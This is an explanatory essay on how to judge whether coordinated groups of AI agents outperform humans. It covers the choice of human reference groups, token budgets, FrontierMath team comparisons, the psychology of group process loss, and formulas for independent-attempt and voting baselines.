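# Defining superhuman performance for coordinated groups of AI agents

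## What "superhuman" means for one system, and what changes with a group

An AI system is superhuman at a task if it does the task better than humans do. The word usually describes a single program, such as a chess engine or a model that reads X-rays, compared with individual people. AI companies now also run language models in groups, in which dozens or even thousands of copies work on one goal and send each other messages. The press often calls such a group a swarm. Whether a swarm is superhuman is harder to settle, because it could be compared with one expert, a team or a whole profession, and the swarm and the humans may use very different amounts of time and money. The term is ambiguous even for a single system, so this section starts there.

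### Chess and chest X-rays

Superhuman performance is easy to identify in chess because players have Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses, and the gap between two ratings predicts how a match will go. A player rated D points below an opponent should expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) of the points. An average serious player is rated about 1500, the best human about 2837, and the best programs about 3700. At that 863-point gap, the best human should expect about 0.7 points from a hundred games, or a draw or two and no wins. Programs earn their ratings mostly by playing other programs, so the exact gap is uncertain, but no plausible correction would bring any human level with the best programs.

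Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had an estimated Elo rating of about 2850. Against a player rated 2837, the Elo formula gives it an expected score of only 52% of the points.

Superhuman performance is harder to establish in radiology. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) claimed in *CheXNet* that their neural network detects pneumonia in chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". Four Stanford radiologists, with between 4 and 28 years of experience, labelled the same 420 images as the model. The researchers had no outside diagnosis to use as the standard, so they scored each of the five readers, including the model, against each of the other four and averaged the results. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both false alarms and missed cases. CheXNet scored 0.435. The radiologists scored 0.442, 0.383,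 0.365 and 0.356, an average of 0.387.

The model beat the average doctor by a margin the researchers found statistically significant, and it beat three of the four individually. It scored 0.007 below the fourth, a difference far too small to tell the two apart on 420 images. The doctors also worked under unusual conditions because they, like the model, saw only the frontal image and no patient history. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite research in which up to 15% of accurate diagnoses needed a side view.

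Four doctors are too few to show where CheXNet stood in the profession, and so whether it was superhuman. Suppose the scores had no measurement error and the four were a random draw from all radiologists. A model at the median of the profession would beat exactly three of the four 25% of the time. A model better than 90% of radiologists would get the same result 29% of the time, so beating three out of four barely distinguishes an ordinary reader from an outstanding one.

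### Thresholds for one system

People who call a system superhuman usually mean that it is better than the typical person, better than nearly all experts, or better than everyone. The chess programs meet all three thresholds. CheXNet easily meets the first, since most people cannot read an X-ray, but its test included too few doctors to show whether it meets the second and gives no basis for claiming the third.

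The essay *Superhuman?*, from the blog One Useful Thing, uses a generous definition, counting a system as superhuman if it is better than most humans, or even most experts. It also gives an example of how much a model's ranking against humans can change. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, its 2023 language model, had scored in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam. A later re-examination put the model in the 69th percentile of all test takers and in the 48th percentile of those who passed. The drop from 69th to 48th comes entirely from excluding the people who failed.

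The best-known attempt to set the thresholds is Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023). It proposes a scale of levels for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The scale also applies to narrow systems that do one thing.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems at this level |
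|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo |
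| 5. Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | the chess program Stockfish, the protein-structure model AlphaFold |

The percentile counts only skilled adults. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English, so a system can't reach a higher level by beating people who never learned the skill. Only the top level is called "superhuman". Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue at Level 4 even though it beat the world champion, but they call their placement of examples approximate. CheXNet's comparison with four doctors is reasonable evidence for Level 2. Testing for Level 4 would require roughly a hundred skilled people or more, and few studies of AI recruit that many.

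Percentile rankings also assume that the task stays the same. *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, a short forum post, describes how DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat a top professional at the strategy game StarCraft II in a best-of-five match but lost to people who used tactics aimed at its weak spots. The post's evidence is little more than links to recorded games, but it draws a useful distinction between ordinary play and play that targets a program's weaknesses. A program that wins 95% of ordinary games can lose repeatedly to an opponent who can steer play into the other 5%. People stopped finding such weaknesses in chess programs long ago, but in computer security, where attackers make a job of looking for them, a high average may matter little.

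Later work has mostly continued to compare AI systems with individual people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) still uses the percentile levels, and the criticism it reports from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel concerns breadth. They object to sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general", and propose five degrees of generality. A newer Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), instead measures superintelligence against large groups of experts.

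Comparing performance with that of individual humans is misleading for a group of AI systems. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition should consider what a system can do, not how it does it. That is sensible for one program, but it means that a thousand cooperating copies count as one system and are compared with one person at a time. By the same standard, forty-five clerks will compile a directory of company boards faster than any single clerk, so "better than 100% of humans", read literally, would make the clerks superhuman at it.

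### What an agent is, and how agents combine

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model reads its task and chooses an action, such as searching the web or running a program. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result. The model reads the result and chooses its next action, repeating this until it stops. An agent can therefore work towards a goal over hundreds of steps, where a chatbot would give a single reply.

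*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents, E is the environment they act in, C is who can send messages to whom, and Ω is the policy that directs the work. In a single-agent system, A has one member. With more than one, most of the practical differences lie in C and Ω.

The simplest arrangement is separate copies. Each agent gets the task and works on it without exchanging messages with the others, and a person or program collects the outputs at the end.

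A lead agent with helpers is closer to an office. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system of this kind that answers research questions. The lead agent plans the search, saves the plan and starts several helpers, usually three to five, each with its own objective and boundaries. The helpers search in parallel and report back. The lead then decides whether more research is needed, and another agent adds the citations. In that version, the helpers could not coordinate with one another, and the lead had to wait for a whole batch to finish before continuing. Early on, several helpers told only to research a semiconductor shortage ran the same searches, a kind of duplication that also happens in human offices.

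Peer agents with a shared message board don't need a manager to assign work. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, identical instructions to look for flaws in 15 open-source software projects, and a forum to coordinate on. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. Because of the arbiter, this is not quite a pure example of peer coordination. Such mixtures are common, and Kim and colleagues have a "hybrid" category for systems in which agents answer to a lead and also talk among themselves.

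From here on, a coordinated group means a set of agents that pursue one goal and can pass each other information or divide the work. Separate copies of an agent do not qualify, but they are useful as a control. *Worse Together* (2026) tests three arrangements on office-like tasks, such as scheduling urgent clinic appointments for several people. The first has a single agent for everybody, the second has one agent per person with no messages between agents, and the third adds messages. Comparing the second and third can isolate how much communication helps or hurts.

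### Four questions about a group

Judging a group raises four questions that matter little for a chess engine: which humans it is compared with, how much of the result comes from coordination, what resources each side may use, and whether the task can show a difference between them. All four apply to one of Anthropic's results. In an internal test on research questions, a system with a lead agent and helpers outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. The lead and the single agent both ran on Claude Opus 4, and the helpers ran on a smaller model.

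That figure compares one AI system with another, so it lacks a human reference, meaning the person or group that a system is claimed to outperform. The reference could be a librarian or a newspaper's research desk, and the system might beat the librarian but lose to the desk. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans may use tools, including AI tools, and suspect the answer depends on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids.

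We also can't credit the whole 90.2% lead to coordination. Anthropic found that, across its products, single agents used about 4 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. If those averages held in this test, the group used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic itself says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in scores. A fair test would compare the group with agents that use the same total number of tokens but cannot communicate, and measure how much of the lead remains.

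The human side also has a budget, which includes the number of workers, their hours and their wages. If forty-five agents work for a night and one researcher works for an afternoon, the difference in their results reflects their budgets as much as their abilities.

Anthropic's example task was to find every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The group split the list among its helpers and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed. Few tasks divide so easily. When Kim and colleagues gave groups and single agents equal computing, the groups' results ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis, which divides into parts, to 70.0% worse on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before. Every multi-agent arrangement they tried did worse than a single agent on the planning game. Agents in a group have to condense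 what they know into messages, and with a fixed computing budget each has less capacity for reasoning. Testing on either task alone would therefore give a misleading picture of how useful groups are.

### Better, faster, more

"Outperforms" can mean that a system produces better results, produces them sooner, or produces more of them. The distinction rarely matters for a single chess engine, which is judged only on whether it wins. It matters a lot for groups, because extra workers most easily add speed and volume.

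A thousand copies of CheXNet would read scans far faster than one copy, and more in a day than any radiology department. Their F1 score would still be 0.435, because identical copies give the same answer to the same image and so miss the same cases of pneumonia.

Language-model agents vary from run to run, so a group of them can in principle correct its members' mistakes. The evidence that groups do so is mixed. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) compared teams of different models with an ideal team that always adopts the answer of whichever member is right. The real teams fell short of this ideal by 6.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and by 41.1% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test. Voting, debate and open discussion all left a gap, which shows that a group can fail to adopt a right answer that one of its members has. The ideal is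 a strict standard, though, since no team knows in advance which member to trust, and a team can fall short of it and still beat each of its members on average.

Speed is easier to achieve. Anthropic cut the time for complex research questions by up to 90% by running helper agents and their tools in parallel. In the forum experiment, the gain was mainly in the number of results. According to a summary by the security-training firm PentesterLab (2026), the 45 agents kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, and separately assigned agents had missed many of them. A longer list of flaws is useful, but its length doesn't show whether a good human analyst would have been unable to find any of them.

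Generating more answers can lead to a better one when there is an easy and reliable way to check them. If a thousand agents each propose a solution and a test identifies the one that works, the group has solved a problem that most of its members could not, possibly without any coordination. A hospital has no such test for X-ray readings and can't tell from the image which of two conflicting readings to believe, so a bigger group mostly produces more readings.

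## The human side of the comparison: one expert, a team or a whole field

Six human references cover most comparisons between a group of AI agents and people:

- the typical person, meaning the median score in some population, usually people who have the relevant skill
- the best person in that population
- the average team, meaning the mean score of several teams that each attempt all the tasks
- the best of those teams
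- the pooled score, meaning the share of tasks that at least one team solved
- a large organisation, such as a company or a research field, whose members divide the work and build on each other's results, often for years

The three team scores always come in the same order. Suppose m teams attempt the same n tasks, and let Sᵢ be the set of tasks that team i solves. Then:

- average team = (|S₁| + … + |Sₘ|) / (m × n)
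- best team = the largest |Sᵢ| / n
- pooled score = |S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₘ| / n

The best team scores at least as much as the average team because an average can't exceed the highest score in it. The pooled score is at least as high as the best team's because it includes everything the best team solved. For example, suppose three teams attempt ten tasks. The first team solves tasks 1 to 4, the second solves 1 to 3, and the third solves 4 and 5. The average team scores 30%, the best team 40%, and the three pooled score 50%. The third team lowers the average because it solves the fewest tasks, but it raises the pooled score because no other team solves task 5.

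A pooled score can only rise as more teams take part, so it means little without the number of teams. Someone with the answer key compiles it afterwards by picking out the correct results, so no team achieves it. If the teams had worked together as one, they might have done better by combining half-finished ideas, or worse by arguing over which answer to submit.

The order does not always hold outside the three team scores. The best person may beat the average team, and sometimes a far larger group. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a 62-move chess game over the internet against "the World", more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. They had a day per move and several strong young players to advise them.

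### The FrontierMath competition

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, compared a model with several of these references. It wanted a human baseline for FrontierMath, its benchmark, which then had 300 mathematics problems ranging from advanced undergraduate work to questions that Fields Medallists find challenging. About forty people competed at MIT in eight teams of four or five. They were a mix of exceptional undergraduates and people with graduate training in a relevant subject. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could use the internet and write code, but couldn't use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team.

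Seven of the problems were "general" ones that a strong undergraduate could attempt. The other sixteen were "advanced" and came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. The AI contestant was OpenAI's o4-mini, run at its medium setting, which led the benchmark at the time.

| | Score on the 23 problems | Score reweighted to match the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
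| Best team | about 26% | not reported |
| All eight teams, pooled | about 35% | about 52% |
| o4-mini | about 22% | about 37% |

o4-mini solved five problems, while the average human team solved between four and five, the best team about six, and the eight teams together eight. The model therefore beat the average team by less than one problem, and Epoch treats the two as roughly equal. Every problem the model solved was also solved by at least one human team.

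The last column of the table corrects for difficulty. FrontierMath had three difficulty tiers, and the hardest tier made up 70% of the competition problems but 40% of the full benchmark. Epoch calculated each side's score within each tier, then averaged those scores, weighting each tier by its share of the full benchmark. This raised every score because the easier tiers counted for more. o4-mini still scored above the average team and below the pooled score.

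Epoch doubted the adjustment. It gives o4-mini a score of 37% on the full benchmark, but the model had scored only 19% when Epoch actually ran it. The most likely explanation is that the easier problems in the competition were easy even for their tier. In that case the adjusted human scores are also too high, by an unknown amount, because the teams never took the full benchmark. The competition also included only three problems from the middle tier, which makes up 40% of the benchmark, so each one counts for about 13 points of the adjusted score. The seven-point gap between o4-mini and the average team is about half the weight of one of these problems.

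The unadjusted scores are also debatable. No team had experts in all four advanced subjects, so the average understates what a properly staffed team could do. The pooled score probably overstates it, since the humans had up to eight attempts at each problem and the model had one. Epoch guessed that the fair figure lay between the two, at 20–30% on the competition problems and 30–50% on the full benchmark. More time would also have helped the humans. A team that took the problems one by one had less than 12 minutes for each, while people who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. The scoring may also have led teams to miss some easy answers, because an advanced problem earned two points and a general one earned one.

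Epoch had also chosen problems that needed little background or suited the participants, because it wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge. It thought AI systems were very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark if breadth counted, since no mathematician knows the frontier of every field the problems cover. So even with the same humans and the same model, the result could depend on which problems Epoch picked.

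### How far models have come on FrontierMath

These results are now out of date. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, found that AI had solved 57% of the problems. This score pools AI results, so comparing it with the average human team would be as lopsided as comparing one model with eight teams combined.

Epoch added a harder set, Tier 4. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the tier's 48 problems, or 31%, up from the previous record of 19%. By September 2026, OpenAI's new flagship model had scored 98%, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Days later, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had solved the one Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved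 before, and that Epoch now considered the tier saturated.

Scores are harder to compare across these dates because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. Some of the 23 competition problems may therefore have been faulty, and Tier 4 shrank to 43 problems. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark and exclusive access to part of it also complicate the comparison. The MIT teams never attempted Tier 4, so there is no human team score to compare with Astra's 98%. Still, Epoch estimates a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest ones take several days. A team of four or five with an afternoon for 23 such problems would be far behind.

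Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems and supplied the answers, so the profession as a whole would score close to 100% with enough time. The same is true of any test with a human-written answer key. An AI system can match the whole field on such a test and can be much faster, but it can't solve more problems.

A test of whether AI can go beyond a whole field needs problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 of them. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them for interest and difficulty from 652 open problems associated with Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none.

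The human pooled score on this set is also zero, because Bloom took only problems that were open in August 2026. Astra's two proofs therefore add to what the field had achieved. They don't show that Astra is better than the field at mathematics, because a set made up only of problems humans hadn't solved can't measure how often humans succeed where Astra fails. Proving a conjecture is also much stronger evidence of superhuman performance if a dozen specialists had worked on it for forty years than if a few people had looked at it and moved on.

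### Outperforming a large organisation

Google DeepMind's definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) uses the most demanding human reference, requiring an ASI to beat large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Genewein and colleagues chose this reference partly because an ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. If the reference were a single expert, they would have to decide whether the copies count as one system or many.

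Their human collective is idealised. Its performance is the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, either through its best member or through a group of the ideal size. This covers cases like Kasparov's game. If involving more people would make the result worse, the collective can leave the task to its best member, so it never does worse than the best person.

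In one illustration, tens of thousands of expert-level people work on a single problem for ten years with the technology available in 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Twenty thousand such people, a group on the scale of a specialised research field or a large corporation, would put in 200,000 person-years of work.

The comparison includes a date because human ability depends on tools. A mathematician can do more with a computer than with a pencil, so a standard based on human ability rises as tools improve. Without a date, humans could meet any standard by first building an ASI and then giving it the task, and no AI system could ever count as better than humans. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build an ASI.

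Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition with no fixed date, though they keep the first one. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, a system is an ASI when it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This is appealing because it directly tests whether people still add anything. But it could set the bar much higher, if people with AI help go on improving the results long after the AI has overtaken people without it. Genewein and colleagues also worry that readers would misunderstand the definition, because people would still be needed to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile, even if they could add no useful thinking to its work.

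Nobody can run the 2010 test as described. The experts would have to forget what they have learned since, and no sponsor would pay for 200,000 years of work to grade one answer. As a partial substitute, a researcher could give the AI system a problem that a large field worked on for a decade without solving. But the system would probably have trained on everything the field published about the problem, including the failed attempts, which would give it an unfair advantage. It is easier to show that a system isn't ASI. If a human team of ordinary size beats the system on even a modest range of tasks, the system doesn't meet the definition, and nobody needs to recruit tens of thousands of people to show it. The definition is useful for saying what ASI means, but it can't be used as a test to confirm that a system has reached it.

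The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an earlier standard in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a "collective superintelligence" as a system of many smaller intellects whose performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Current systems include companies and scientific communities, so the bar is similar to DeepMind's. But Bostrom's term also specifies how the system is built. A single enormous model could qualify as DeepMind's ASI but not as a collective superintelligence, while a vastly larger and better-organised human civilisation could be a collective superintelligence without any AI. Bostrom's standard also changes over time because it is relative to current systems. He remarks that humanity today might come close to qualifying by the standards of the Pleistocene, when there were at most a thousandth as many people. DeepMind avoids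 this problem by fixing a date for the comparison.

For a standard with numbers in it there is Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the energy they can use, and Chojecki ranks AI systems in a similar spirit, from fixed scripts at level 0 to superintelligence at level 5. The human reference at level 5 is the "expert ensemble", a group of experts who do the same tasks under the same constraints, including price caps. Tasks fall into families, such as web work or software repair, and for each family the system's margin is

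m = (q_A − q_H) / σ

where q_A and q_H are the average quality of the system's and the experts' work, on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ is the standard error of the difference. The system needs a margin of, for example, 2 in every family.

A researcher could calculate this, unlike the other two definitions. But m measures how certain the lead is, and even a very small lead can be certain. Suppose the difference in quality varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.3. To reach a margin of 2, the system needs an average lead of about 0.27 in a family of five tasks, the minimum Chojecki allows, but only 0.01 in a family of 3,600. The definition also doesn't specify how many experts make up an ensemble or how they combine their work, so two laboratories could apply it correctly and compare their systems with very different ensembles. Level 5 also has conditions unrelated to outperforming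 people, so a system that outperformed every expert ensemble but had stopped improving itself would not qualify.

### When human groups beat their members

All three definitions assume that a group of experts is harder to outperform than one expert, which is usually true. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, an article from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that organised humans are already a kind of superhuman intelligence compared with any one of them. A hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any person who works there. Its staff specialise, teach each other and catch each other's mistakes, and ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one.

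The article collects supporting experiments, several of them very old. In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave logic puzzles to people working alone and to groups of four. On the first three puzzles, the groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts and the individuals in 5 of 63. Shaw also recorded which suggestions the groups rejected. On the two hardest puzzles, which nobody solved, most of the rejected suggestions were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. This is good evidence of error correction. But four people who never spoke would also have had four chances to find the answer, and in 1955 Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon showed that the extra chances alone could explain much of Shaw's result.

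In other experiments, groups had only a limited advantage. In 1952 Donald Taylor and William Faust had people play twenty questions alone, in pairs and in fours. Groups did better than individuals, but fours did no better than pairs, and both used more total working time per answer than a person alone. Robert Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better than individuals at completing vocabulary items and limericks and at solving crosswords, but not at making them, possibly because anyone who sees the answer to a clue can say it, whereas a person making a crossword has to keep the whole grid consistent.

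The psychologist Ivan Steiner gave the standard account of such failures in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972). Every group has a potential, which is what it would achieve if it used its members perfectly, and

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Steiner attributed process loss to poor coordination and reduced motivation. In Max Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments of the 1880s, groups of eight pulled with about half the combined force of eight people pulling separately. Some of them pulled at slightly different moments, and some probably didn't pull as hard as they could.

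A group's potential depends on the task. On an additive task, such as pulling a rope, it is the sum of what the members can do. On a disjunctive task, where one right answer is enough, it is the best member's performance on that question, so over a set of questions it equals the members' pooled score. On a conjunctive task, such as climbing a mountain roped together, the group goes at the pace of its weakest member. A bigger team therefore helps on additive tasks, can help on disjunctive ones and may do worse on conjunctive ones. The AI teams that failed to adopt their best member's right answer had a process loss in Steiner's sense.

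Working as a group can greatly reduce output even when every contribution counts, as in brainstorming. Taylor and two colleagues found in 1958 that four people thinking separately produced nearly twice as many different ideas as four people working together in a room. In later experiments, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced much of the difference to people having to take turns speaking. A team that meets is therefore a weaker human baseline for generating ideas than the same people working separately.

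A tester could measure a human team once and reuse the result if teams had a general ability that predicted their performance across tasks. Anita Woolley and colleagues claimed to find such an ability in *Science* in 2010. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included visual puzzles, moral judgements, negotiation and checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for over 40% of the variation. This "collective intelligence" was only weakly related to the members' average or highest intelligence, and more closely related to how well they read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

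Critics have disputed both halves of the claim. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported in 2017 that the members' own IQs explained about 80% of the differences in group intelligence in their experiments. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the published data and found little support for a single general factor. Woolley and her collaborators answered in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies and 1,356 groups, which again found both a general factor and a larger role for how members worked together than for their individual skill. Until the dispute is settled, testers should measure human teams on the task in question and not assume that a team good at one thing will be good at the next.

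A reader's reply to AI Impacts raises a more basic objection to treating organisations as superhuman. When a modern chess program makes a strange move, a grandmaster has to conclude that the move is probably good, but nobody assumes the same of a company's strange decisions. Outsiders often see a corporation's mistake years before the corporation corrects it, and its share price may jump on the day it dismisses the chief executive responsible. On this view, an organisation has far more capacity than any of its members but can still make worse decisions than some of them.

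The site answered that efficiency is relative. A company may make mistakes that a market can see and still far exceed what one person could manage. Both points are right, and they concern different tasks. One person can't run an airline but might well write a better novel or strategy document than the airline's whole staff could. So a claim that an AI group outperforms a company needs to name the task, because on some tasks the company is easier to beat than its best employee.

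### A team game and a pooled forecast

Some activities come with a group on the human side already. Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five, and in April 2019 OpenAI's system OpenAI Five won two games in a row against OG, the reigning world champions. Five copies of one neural network controlled a hero (a game character) each. They didn't exchange messages, but they received nearly the same information about the game, and training encouraged them to play for the team. The reward for hero i was

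rᵢ = (1 − τ) × ρᵢ + τ × ρ̄

where ρᵢ is the hero's own reward, ρ̄ is the team's average and τ is a number that OpenAI called "team spirit". At τ = 0 each copy plays for itself, and at τ = 1 all five share the same reward.

The human reference is unusually clear. Each side had five players, the same clock and the same objective, and OG had a good claim to be the best team in the world. OpenAI's system won both games, but an equally strong opponent would do that 25% of the time. OpenAI then let the public play, and the system won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though 29 teams beat it, 42 times in total. The match with OG allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes, so the result was superhuman, at most, for a restricted version of Dota. OpenAI retired the system afterwards, and nobody tested it against professionals on the full game.

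Forecasting can also use a group as the human reference, but its members don't have to meet. The term "superforecaster" originally meant a person with an exceptional record of predicting events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that recent AI studies use "superforecaster level" for the combined predictions of several expert forecasters. A reader who takes the phrase to mean one talented person will underestimate the performance it requires.

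The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the probability a forecaster gave to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 90%, 60% and 30%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, an average of 0.22. The median forecast, 60%, scores 0.16, which is better than the average but worse than the best individual score. But over many questions, different people give the best answer and their errors partly cancel, so a pooled forecast can score better overall than everyone who contributed to it.

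Taking the median forecast is a fairer way to pool human answers than the method behind the 35% score in the FrontierMath competition, which counted a problem as solved if any team had the right answer. Identifying that team required the answer key. A median forecast is available before anyone knows the outcome, so a real organisation could use it to make decisions.

Lee and colleagues cite ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding questions about events that haven't happened yet, so that no model can have read the answers. In its summer 2024 round, where lower scores are better, the pooled superforecasters scored 0.096, the median forecast of the general public scored 0.121, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, scored 0.122. The model was therefore about level with a crowd of ordinary people and clearly worse than a crowd of experts. Lee and colleagues infer that such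 a model had probably overtaken the average individual by a wide margin. The models are long out of date, but newer ones will still need to be compared with the average individual, a crowd of ordinary people and a crowd of experts.

Each of those comparisons sets one AI system against many people, but the forecasting site Metaculus has compared a group of AI systems with a group of people. It combined the best AI entrants from its earlier contests into one forecast and compared it with about ten expert forecasters on roughly 100 questions. The AI side gets the same benefit from pooling as the humans do, and its members don't need to communicate with each other.

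## Telling coordination apart from many separate attempts

A hundred agents that never exchange a message will usually solve more tasks than one agent, because they get a hundred tries. The independent-attempts baseline is the score that a group's agents reach on the same total budget without communicating. The group has to beat this baseline before any of its success can be attributed to communication.

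### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

If an agent solves a task with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that n separate attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If n = 10 agents work independently and each succeeds with probability p = 0.1, all ten fail 35% of the time, so at least one succeeds 65% of the time. If ten agents that communicate also score 65%, communicating has not improved their success rate.

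The formula works for a single task, but putting a benchmark's average success rate into it gives too high a baseline when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose the agent has p = 0.2 on half the tasks and p = 0 on the other half. Its average is still 10%, but ten attempts now succeed on 89% of the easier half and none of the harder half, or 45% overall. A tester who put the 10% average into the formula would expect 65%, and would wrongly conclude that communicating had lowered the score of a group that reached 55%, when it had raised the score by ten points. Uneven difficulty always lowers the baseline, because raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 24 points to the result, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0 removes all 65.

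The effect can be large. In the FrontierMath competition, the average human team solved 19% of the problems, so the formula predicts that the eight teams together would solve 81%. They solved 35%, because they tended to solve the same problems.

A tester can avoid the error by working task by task. If an agent succeeds in s of N solo trials at a task, the chance that k trials drawn at random from those N include a success is

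1 − C(N − s, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The tester then averages the results over the tasks. An agent that solved a game in 6 of 64 trials, for example, gives three separate agents a 26% chance.

### Copies that make the same choices

If copies of an agent always behaved identically, the success probability p would be 1 or 0 on every task, and ten copies that each averaged 10% would together still solve only 10% of tasks. Real copies vary from run to run, but they can be surprisingly alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them named their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) "mvp-game-loop". In another test, each agent in a group had to create something impressive, and over half chose either a ray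 tracer (a program that draws scenes by following rays of light) or a compiler. The agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

These examples concern names and projects, so they don't measure how often copies fail at the same tasks. Anthropic also expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they will have different histories and come from different companies. But it expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. A hundred copies may therefore be equivalent to far fewer than a hundred separate experts, and telling the copies to try different things could be one of the easier ways for communication to help.

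### Knowing which attempt succeeded

The 65% figure also depends on having a perfect checker, and Lean is close to one for proofs. When no such checker is available, as with X-rays, people often use the answer that most attempts give instead.

Voting produces far fewer correct answers. With p = 0.1, a majority of ten attempts (six or more) is right about once in 7,000 tasks. If the most common answer wins and the wrong answers all differ, two correct attempts are enough, and at least two are correct 26% of the time. Voting does better when agents are usually right. With p = 0.6, a majority of eleven attempts is right 75% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785 as an argument about juries. By the same reasoning, on a yes-or-no question with p below 0.5, adding voters makes the majority more likely to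 be wrong.

Another substitute is to have a language model check the work. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of AI verifiers with those of an automatic grader. When the verifiers gave a verdict, they approved 49% of the submissions that the grader rejected and wrongly rejected fewer than 19% of the good ones. If such a verifier went through ten attempts with p = 0.1 and accepted the first one it approved, its choice would be right only about 18% of the time, even if it never rejected a correct attempt. A perfect checker would raise the success rate from 10% to 65%, so the verifier's errors remove most of the possible gain.

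### What a group can add

In 1955 Lorge and Solomon modelled Shaw's puzzle-solving groups with the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n. They had in mind puzzles whose answer everyone recognises once someone says it, so the group can check answers perfectly. Individuals succeeded in 8% of their attempts at Shaw's first three puzzles. At that rate, the formula gives four people working separately a 28% chance that at least one succeeds, whereas her groups succeeded 53% of the time. Having four attempts instead of one therefore accounts for nearly half of the groups' advantage over individuals, and the evidence for the rest comes from only 15 group attempts.

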